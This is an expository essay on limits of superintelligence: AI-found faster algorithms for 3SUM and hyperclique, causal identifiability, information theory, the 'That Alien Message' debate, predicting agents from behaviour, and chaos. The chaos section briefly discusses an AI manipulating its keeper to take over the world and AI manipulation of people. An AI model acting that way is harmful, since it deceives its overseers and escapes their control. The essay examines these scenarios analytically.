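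*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the running-time exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

Earlier researchers had reduced both problems to a task about multiplying tables of numbers. One table has N rows and only D columns, the other has D rows and N columns, and the task is to calculate about N²/√D of the N² entries in their product. Calculating those entries one at a time takes D multiplications each, or about N²√D altogether. A fast method that calculates all N² entries together takes slightly more than N² steps. Claude adapted a fast method from 1982 so that it skips the operations needed only for unwanted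 entries. When D is small enough compared with N, this takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than there are entries in the full product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas, but with algebraic identities that didn't work.

Researchers had designed the reductions to show that the table task must be hard. When the task turned out to be easier than they thought, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for every problem connected to it, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures.

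Leaving aside constant factors, the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the work only if the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The shortest-paths method would need a network of about 10⁶⁰² points to do the same.

### Why the evidence for hardness misled

In November, three papers refuted the hyperclique hypothesis as well. In its simplest form, it concerns n points and links that each join three of them. The task is to find four points such that every three of them are linked, and the hypothesis was that no method is substantially faster than checking all sets of four, which takes about n⁴ steps. Alman, Li and colleagues (2026) used a result from ChatGPT 6 Pro to refute it in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) refuted this simplest form in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is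 False*, as did Fischer (2026) in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*. Fischer credits AI with almost the entire result.

One of the main arguments for the hypothesis had been a correct proof. In ordinary graphs, where each link joins two points, programs can find triangles quickly by using fast matrix multiplication. In 2018 Andrea Lincoln, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved that the natural extension of this method to links that join three points saves no time. They took this as evidence that no other algebraic method would save time either.

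But their proof covers only calculations that write the answer as one long sum of products. Alman and colleagues show how restrictive that is with the expression

(x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ) × (y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ)

For n = 1,000, any such sum of products needs at least a million terms. A program that works out the two brackets before multiplying them needs only 2,001 multiplications. The new hyperclique algorithm also multiplies in several stages, so the 2018 proof doesn't apply to it.

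The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had not settled this question. A faster hyperclique method also speeds up Max-3-SAT, which asks for the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A Max-3-SAT problem with n variables can have around n³ clauses, and every known translation into 3-SAT adds variables in proportion to the number of clauses. The translated formula can then have so many variables that a slightly faster 3-SAT algorithm does not help.

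### P versus NP and other open questions

P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower than polynomial time, so P versus NP is still open, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The algorithms don't affect proofs that a problem is NP-hard, such as Cooper's for inference in Bayesian networks, because those proofs only compare the difficulty of problems.

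The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture has survived too. It says that, given two lists of n yes/no vectors, no method can find a pair, one from each list, with no "yes" in the same position substantially faster than checking all n² pairs. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implied the conjecture, but the conjecture doesn't imply the hypothesis, so it could still be true. Chukhin proved a version of the conjecture without any assumption, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers. It is also unknown whether any method can solve satisfiability problems with clauses of unlimited length substantially faster than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables.

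NDTV reports that the new results do not directly break existing encryption. An algorithm that is faster only for formulas too large to write down does not help break keys of a few thousand bits.

### How much an assumed limit is worth

AI models refuted these decades-old assumptions within weeks of one another. Not all specialists had believed them. Ryan Williams had long doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, while Paturi was surprised by its refutation, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Years of failed attempts show that a problem is hard for the people who tried it and the methods they used, but they are weaker evidence that it would be hard for a better reasoner.

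The assumptions were nevertheless so nearly right that using them to estimate how long a real computation would take would have caused no noticeable error. But first improvements can lead to larger ones. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent for multiplying n-by-n matrices from 3 to about 2.81, and Alman and colleagues give the present figure as 2.25. Progress can also be quick now. Four days after the two companies' announcements, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, completed the paper that cut the crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ to 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

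A superintelligence could not refute Turing's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but it might refute P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would refute it, but could still be useless in practice if it took n¹⁰⁰ steps, because a formula with ten variables would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

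## What observations cannot settle, however well they are analysed

AI refuted the hardness assumptions of 2026 by finding better methods for fully specified problems, but better methods don't help when the data don't contain enough information to determine the answer. If a scale shows only the combined weight of two boxes, no amount of rereading it or analysing the readings will reveal how much each box weighs.

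Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two accounts of the world, A and B:

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)

If two hypotheses, A and B, give every possible set of observations the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. A reasoner that thought A twice as likely as B at the start should still think so after a million observations.

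Statisticians call a fact identifiable if enough data of the available kind would settle it. If two boxes are weighed together, the weight of each isn't identifiable from the total, but also weighing one box alone settles both. Cosmologists have the same problem with some properties of the universe. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) notes that certain combinations of these properties produce nearly identical signals, and that only several independent kinds of measurement can separate them.

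### Two lights and three explanations

Questions about cause and effect are often unidentifiable. Suppose a control panel has two lights, X and Y, and an AI has a huge collection of snapshots of the panel taken at random moments. Both lights are on in 45% of the snapshots, both are off in 45%, only X is on in 5%, and only Y is on in 5%.

Perhaps X causes Y: something switches X at random, and Y copies it 90% of the time. Perhaps Y causes X in the same way. Or a hidden switch may control both lights, each of which copies it about 95% of the time. All three explanations predict exactly the same four percentages, so a billion more snapshots would not favour any of them. They differ only in what happens when somebody overrides the normal controls and turns a light on by hand:

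| Explanation | Chance that Y is on after someone turns X on | Chance that X is on after someone turns Y on |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 90% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden switch controls both | 50% | 50% |

If someone turns X on ten times and Y comes on in nine of them, that result is about 40 times more probable if X causes Y than under either of the other explanations. Those ten trials would therefore give more evidence about the cause than a billion snapshots.

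Observation alone can sometimes reveal which of two things causes the other. A video would help if one light always changed just before the other. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that it may also be possible to work out the direction when chance enters the system in a different way. Patterns among three or more variables can help too. If A and B are unrelated but C is correlated with both, then C probably causes neither, because a common cause would normally make A and B correlated.

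### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three layers. The lowest is about what one would see, such as how often patients who take a drug survive. The middle is about what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by giving everyone the drug. The top is about what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it.

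*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap between the first two layers with an invented disease. Some people are naturally resistant to it, and only they can develop a certain symptom. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with the symptom and withhold it from the rest. The percentages below are survival rates calculated from the probabilities in the example.

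| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom (24%) | 100% | 70% |
| Patients without it (76%) | 2% | 31% |
| All patients, as the doctors treated them | 74% | 32% |
| All patients, if everyone got the same treatment | 25% | 40% |

A drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, and a hospital's doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients. In the hospital's records, patients who took the drug therefore survive more than twice as often as those who did not, even though more people would die if everyone took it than if no one did.

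An AI could calculate the bottom row from the records by averaging the first two rows, weighted by the share of patients in each. This is correct only if nothing except the symptom affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. The records in the table cannot confirm this, so the AI would need context about how the doctors made their decisions.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers any system in which each observed variable depends on earlier variables and on unobserved background factors. For almost every such system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, and there are no exceptions between seeing and doing. More computing time, memory or data of the same kind would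 not answer the remaining questions.

The proof constructs a rival system that produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions. If the variables in the true system affect one another, the rival can have a single hidden factor that sets them all, like the hidden switch behind the two lights. If they don't affect one another, the rival can include an effect that doesn't change the observations.

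Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such a hidden effect. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient. Two types recover whether or not they are treated, but one takes the treatment and the other refuses it. The third type takes it and stays ill, as it would without treatment. The fourth refuses it and stays ill, but would recover if treated. Half of those who take the treatment recover, and so do half of those who refuse it, so the treatment looks useless. But giving it to everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

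A randomised trial would reveal this, because a coin toss rather than the patient's type would determine who gets the treatment. But suppose a trial finds that half the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. In the second case, the treated patients who didn't recover would have recovered without the treatment. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, but a blood test that predicted who benefits could.

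The theorem applies to an AI that has only passive observations and no other knowledge of how they arose. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations combined with assumptions about the system are often enough to infer causes without running an experiment. An AI can also read about experiments that other people have run. A published drug trial, for example, is evidence about interventions even for an AI that took no part in it.

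Observation can leave a lot unknown. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs worst-case systems of n variables in which a short, fixed description answers every question about what one would see, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits that grows as n². Doubling the number of variables therefore roughly quadruples the information missing even after unlimited observation. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) reaches a related result for electronic health records, which reflect both a patient's physiology and the way a hospital tests and treats people. Under its assumptions, the records alone cannot separate the two.

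### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory has a general rule about analysing data. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that for any calculation t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A snapshot of light X gives 0.53 bits of information about light Y. If a camera reports the state of X wrongly 10% of the time, its report gives only 0.32 bits about Y, and no software that works from the report alone can raise that figure. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate is consistent with this rule because it adds stored information about the shapes of letters.

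Grosso and colleagues apply this to physics. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and an automatic system has microseconds to decide which to keep. A larger AI model cannot recover what the detector never recorded. Similarly, training a model on rotated copies of galaxy images helps it learn that orientation doesn't matter, but the copies contain no new evidence about galaxies.

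Mutual information ignores the cost of computing, however. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore defined a version for an observer who can use only a limited set V of prediction rules. Let H_V(Y) be the observer's average surprise at Y when using the best rule in V without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) the same quantity after seeing X. The surprise at an outcome is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave it. The usable information, called predictive V-information, is

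I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, computation can increase it. Suppose Y records whether two fair coins match, and an observer can use only rules that take one symbol as input. Either coin alone gives the observer no information about Y. The two coins together contain one full bit about Y, but the observer can use it only after a program compares the coins and writes "same" or "different" as a single symbol.

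Encryption also shows the difference. With a public-key system such as RSA, an intercepted message contains everything needed to recover the original text. Only the amount of computing required protects it, so a superintelligence with a fast enough method could read it. If the sender instead combines the message with a random key of the same length and uses that key only once, every text of that length is equally compatible with what was intercepted, so no intelligence could read the message without the key.

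Both messages look like noise, so an AI's failure to find an answer in some data doesn't show that the answer isn't there. Showing that the data can't settle the question requires two accounts that predict the same data but imply different answers, as with the two lights.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known dispute about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data began with a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average person is much smarter than in our world. Stars begin to flicker, transmitting about four million bits that turn out to be a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third picture, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

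Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but the system would take it seriously.

On average, one bit of data cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is unrelated to a question provides no information about it. The first limit still allows a lot to be learned from little data. If a theory took 10,000 bits to write down, 10,000 well-chosen bits of evidence could in principle single it out, and an uncompressed one-megapixel colour frame has 24 million bits. But the frame can help to choose between theories of gravity only if some of its bits depend on which theory is true.

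For the motion of the apple, the answer is essentially no. At 30 frames a second, the third frame comes 1/15 of a second after the first. An apple released at the first frame has by then fallen

½ × 9.8 m/s² × (1/15 s)² ≈ 2.2 cm

Relativity changes this distance by at most about one part in a billion, or 0.02 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the correction is about 50 million times smaller than a pixel. Locating the apple that precisely by averaging would take more than 10¹⁵ photons, but a million pixels collecting 10,000 photons each gather only 10¹⁰. Even a perfect measurement would not show that relativity caused the difference, because gravity a billionth stronger would have the same effect, and the observer has to estimate its strength from the same video.

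The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that three frames would not even support Newton's theory, in which all masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than this attraction does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

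Simpler explanations also fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI must assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The video also doesn't show how gravity changes with distance. Further frames soon add little, since the two-thousandth mostly repeats the earlier ones.

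titotal's essay includes a picture of an apple and one of grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that produced them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's law, so pictures like these cannot by themselves establish either.

One reply from defenders of Yudkowsky's claim is that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind thoroughly familiar with curved geometry. Simplicity matters because Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives more weight to shorter hypotheses. But a complete explanation of the video must also describe a planet, an apple and a camera, which probably takes many more bits than the law of gravity. The hypothesis that things near the ground accelerate downwards is shorter than any account that derives this from curved spacetime.

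Another reply is that the video shows much more than the apple's motion. Shadows reveal the position of the light source, water drops bend light, and blades of grass sag under their own weight. Evidence about light could lead to the theory of electromagnetism and then towards relativity, which is roughly the route Einstein took. Even a computer-generated apple is evidence about its maker's world. These clues do make the video more informative than titotal's analysis of falling objects suggests. But an ordinary camera records only three totals for each pixel, for red, green and blue light, which discards nearly all the spectral detail a physicist would want.

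Einstein needed few new observations, as defenders also point out, but he already knew Maxwell's equations, special relativity and the results of centuries of astronomy. These results included the fact that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. A real AI would have such knowledge too, and titotal agrees that it could reach general relativity much faster than people did if it had the same information.

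### Having an idea and having grounds for it

Much of the disagreement comes from two readings of the claim. titotal takes it to mean that the AI would deduce the theory and give it a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky's wording requires only that the theory be on a list of serious candidates.

A system needs mathematics and computing power to come up with a theory, but it needs observations that are more probable under that theory than under its rivals to have grounds for preferring it. If the system thought Newton's theory a thousand times more likely than Einstein's before it saw the apple fall, seeing the fall would not change those odds. Yudkowsky may well be right that a superintelligence would think of general relativity that early, but titotal is right that it would have no good reason to believe the theory.

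The list is still valuable because the system can use it to choose what to observe next. An AI considering both theories could calculate that they disagree about Mercury's orbit and about how far the Sun bends starlight, and then ask for telescope observations to test them. A commenter in *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that thinking of the right hypothesis is most of the mental work. The discussion concerned a program that found physical laws in data after its designers told it to look for conserved quantities. Yudkowsky agreed there that the program was not evidence for his claim about superintelligence.

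Researchers have begun to test whether AI can come up with such ideas. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it would arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes some early attempts. One model, trained on text from before 1900, mostly failed, though it did suggest that light might break up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. Another, limited to text from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because its training data included some later material.

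In a different experiment, researchers gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and it came up with a different wrong law for each. Those orbits did contain enough information to find the law, so this was a failure of reasoning that a better model could correct.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's language models are structurally unable to leap from experience to new axioms, as Einstein did. That is probably too strong. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the planetary experiment, called this a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

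### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

The same limits apply to predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who sees an AI's choices and their results but not its internal workings. The paper assumes that the AI has an internal model of how its world works, that this model correctly predicts the effect of each choice in the training environment, and that the AI picks whatever it expects to work best.

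In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The AI's choice depends on how well it believes each treatment would work for the other 60% if their blood pressure improved. Its past behaviour does not reveal that belief.

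The observer can still work out a range for each treatment. Treatment 1 works for all of the 40%, so the AI must expect it to succeed in between 40% and 100% of all patients. Treatment 0 works for half of the 40%, so its range is 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the AI might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that fit all the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%. In the other, the rates would be 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0.

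The AI becomes predictable if the new situation is similar enough to the old one. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates, the ranges would no longer overlap and the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1. Watching the AI in several different environments also narrows the ranges.

If the AI learns that something about its environment has changed, but not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice it might make. The same is true if nobody knows how the AI's real aim relates to the outcome the observer measures. Past behaviour also cannot show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, if a fair decision means one that would have worked equally well had a patient belonged to another group.

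The mathematics is the same whoever the observer is, so it also limits how well an AI could predict a person from a record of past choices. The result does not set this limit for an observer who can examine the agent's internal model directly or test the agent in the new situation.

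## Chaos and the growth of small errors

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially, so even a forecaster who knows exactly how the system works and measures it well can't predict it for long. Some writers conclude that chaos limits what any intelligence could do. Others reply that an agent can often control a system it can't predict.

### The prediction horizon

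One of the simplest chaotic systems is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, it goes to 0.6, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. If a forecaster measures the start as 0.301, the error doubles at each step, and after seven steps the forecast is 0.528 when the true value is 0.4.

In general, a small starting error δ grows after a time t to about

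δ × e^(λt)

The Greek letter λ stands for the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which very small errors grow. It is positive in a chaotic system, and for the doubling number it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is good until a time T at which δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

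With a starting error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, T is 6.6 steps.

*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) stresses that λ, the rate at which small errors grow, is a property of the system and doesn't depend on how well anyone can measure it. A better forecaster can only reduce the initial error δ, and this has little effect because the length of a forecast depends on the logarithm of δ. Measuring the doubling number a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten steps, however good it already was.

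The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the true law and that errors stay small. *Predictability in the large* points out that once errors are large, the horizon may be unrelated to λ. In a turbulent fluid, for example, errors in the smallest eddies grow very fast but take much longer to affect the large ones. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues therefore define other measures of error growth for such systems.

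### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Consider two parallel paths the ball might take, a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the directions of the surface differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

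(2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and λ is at least ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², about 244 million, which turns the width of an atom into 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
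|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 12 |
| Quantum minimum (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres) | 22 |

By the formula, a thousandfold better measurement buys about 4.3 more bounces.

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit, but the uncertainty principle allows much greater precision for something as heavy as a pinball. The last row of the table applies a formula from Albrecht and Phillips (2012), *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, to an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second. (Their own estimates are 8 collisions for billiards, where the balls travel farther between collisions, and 25 for bumper cars.) The quantum limit is therefore nearer 22 bounces than 12. That is still low, since predicting the last ten bounces requires a measurement millions of times finer than the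 width of an atom.

### The case for ceilings

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue that some skills have a provable ceiling. The paper considers a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. The superintelligence could build better instruments and theories, but some error would always remain, for example from heat or quantum effects. If chaos amplifies that error until it affects something people care about, even a superintelligence cannot forecast it reliably beyond a certain time horizon. Plans that depend on such forecasts fail too, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

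AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, computers are far better than people. In pinball, neither people nor computers can plan beyond a few bounces. The page also criticizes stories in which an AI says one sentence to its keeper, which slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation and starts a chain of events that ends with the AI taking over the world. This is a good objection to any plan in which the AI acts once and must foresee everything that follows, but it is much weaker against an AI that can watch what happens and act again.

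Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable. Measuring the doubling number to three decimal places isn't enough to predict its value after 50 steps, but for almost any starting value it spends a tenth of its time between 0.4 and 0.5. Simulations can get such averages right even when they get the details wrong. *How chaotic is chaos?* explains that a computed path soon leaves the true path from the same starting point, but stays close to a true path that started somewhere slightly different. The statistics are enough for many purposes. For example, an insurer needs to know roughly how many storms to expect in a decade, but doesn't need to know when each one will happen.

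The two exceptions are systems whose statistics change unpredictably over time and systems whose statistics depend on exactly how they started. Heninger and Johnson say that some patterns may survive even in these systems, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy among eddies of different sizes. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the lost detail.

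### Chaos in brains

*Chaos in Humans* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) argues that chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. It finds both chaotic and non-chaotic activity at nearly every scale. In one experiment, researchers flashed light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below nine flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above nine, the pattern repeated every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it was chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smells normally fires chaotically but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal meets a smell it has learned.

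Chaos is hard to prove from recordings, because random noise can look the same. *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* avoided this problem by building a model of a lobster neuron and calculating λ for the model. λ was positive over a wide range of input currents and zero at lower currents, so the same cell may be chaotic or not depending on its input. Irregular firing doesn't prove chaos either. *The Dynamics of Balanced Spiking Neuronal Networks* proves that one common type of simulated network fires irregularly without being chaotic.

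The evidence that whole brains are chaotic is mixed. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity recorded from the scalp is chaotic, although AI Impacts considers it clear that activity during an epileptic seizure is. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* reports recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 20 people over 3 to 12 days as they talked, slept and used their phones. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, and changes in behaviour came with short chaotic bursts. This suggests that people are predictable much of the time but harder to predict when they switch activities.

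AI Impacts overgeneralizes when it claims that where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would not match it for more than a second. It confuses the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor with the time over which predictions stay accurate. During a seizure, errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An error of one part in a million must double 20 times to become as large as the signal, which takes 6 to 10 seconds. In a network of guinea-pig neurons that AI Impacts also cites, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so the same growth takes at most 0.2 seconds. At either rate, nobody could use such a copy to predict a person's exact thoughts tomorrow.

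Heninger and Johnson add that chaos may make it much harder to emulate a brain on a computer. If neurons amplify the random motion of their molecules, a model that treats each neuron as a simple unit may leave out something essential. This is a strong objection to predicting what a particular person will do. It is a weaker objection to building a machine that thinks like a person, because the original brain would not repeat itself exactly either, and a simulation might be able to use random numbers in place of the molecular noise.

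AI Impacts suspects that brains need chaos for some of what they do, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis suggesting that chaos helps brains calculate probabilities. Even if it does, a computer might be able to calculate them in another way.

### Steering without forecasting

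AI Impacts concludes from the pinball calculation that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Its own account of professional players contradicts this. They repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They can score heavily because this keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. The highest possible score therefore cannot be inferred from the 12-bounce limit on forecasts.

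An agent can also control chaotic motion directly if it can keep observing and correcting it. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) describes the data-rate theorem, which gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable system steady. In the basic version, if errors in one direction grow by a factor g at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ g bits per step, which is about 2.3 bits for fivefold growth.

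To aim a pinball so that it follows a chosen path for 100 bounces, a player would need to know its starting position to about 70 decimal digits, which is physically impossible. If the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, 2.3 bits of new information each time could in principle be enough. Kawan proves that keeping a chaotic system within a region may take less information than keeping it on an exact path, and takes none if the system naturally stays there.

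Sensitivity to small changes can make a system controllable with less force. The Lorenz system, a simple model of a fluid heated from below, follows a path with two wings like a butterfly's and switches between them at irregular times. In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), a controller kept a simulated Lorenz system in one wing with small pushes, because the system amplified an early push. The model had three variables, and the controller had its equations.

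*Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a wind-tunnel experiment on a simplified model of a car, fitted with 64 pressure sensors and two movable flaps at the back. Over 300 runs of 40 seconds each, an AI controller learned by trial and error to move the flaps in response to the turbulent air. It cut drag by 3.64%, compared with 2% for the best conventional controller. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replayed the same flap movements without sensor feedback, so the controller succeeded by responding to the current state of the air. It didn't need to predict every eddy, though a 3.64% cut is far from full control of the flow.

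Larger systems are harder to control. *Reinforcement-learning control of turbulence transition in the modified Hasegawa-Wakatani system* (2026) trained an AI to calm turbulence in a simulated plasma. The main difficulty was that results varied widely between runs and most changes to the control strategy made little difference. This gave the AI little information about how to improve. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes that most research on steering weather by exploiting chaos has used toy models.

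Control also reduces the need for long forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a decision-maker who can adjust to new forecasts as they arrive, and found that short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones. Critics of the ceiling argument go further, saying that speed, force and foresight are substitutes, so a fast controller can manage with poor predictions and weak pushes. This substitution fails when a decision is hard to reverse. A summary by the American Economic Association gives the example of farmers, who must choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot change them if the weather turns bad.

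Controlling a person's brain precisely would be much harder than moving flaps. AI Impacts explains that a controller must act faster than errors grow and counter the disturbances that chaos amplifies. If those disturbances include the motion of molecules inside the brain, the controller would need to intervene on that scale, which is impossible through conversation. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. But fraudsters and advertisers already influence people without simulating their neurons or determining their every thought. AI Impacts had not studied the most effective brainwashing by humans, but suggests doing so as a check. That would show the minimum amount of manipulation that is possible, though a superintelligence might do better.

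### Proofs and judgements

The horizon formula and the fivefold growth of errors on the idealised pinball table are mathematical results, as is the data-rate theorem for systems that meet its assumptions. Nobody has proved that chaos keeps a superintelligence close to human level at any broad task, such as running a company or winning a war. Whether it does depends on how much of the task involves chaotic systems, whether the AI can avoid or control them, and how much predictable structure people have overlooked.

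AI Impacts concedes much of this. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and engineers can sometimes design a system to avoid chaos. Computer chips, for example, hold each bit at 0 or 1, so small disturbances die away. Some things are also unpredictable for reasons other than chaos. The slow flow of rock that drives earthquakes may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure conditions deep inside a fault, and better instruments might help.

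Critics also object that if chaos made planning useless, people couldn't plan either, yet they have travelled to the Moon. Showing that a superintelligence would do little better than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities that can be found. Nobody has shown this, and the continuing progress of science makes it unlikely. The critics' view that an AI could far exceed human ability is also a judgement, but a more plausible one.

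Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman offer some indirect evidence for the opposite view. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman took this to mean that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, and concluded that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers the conclusion unlikely, and replies that leaders may be selected partly for other qualities, such as charisma. People do many things badly that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

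## Simulation experiments on weather prediction

Weather is the best-measured test of a claimed limit on prediction, because forecasters publish predictions every day and can compare them with what happened. For half a century, most meteorologists have believed that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead, however good the instruments and computers. AI weather models have given researchers new ways to test this belief, but it has proved hard to tell whether a limit comes from the atmosphere or from the model.

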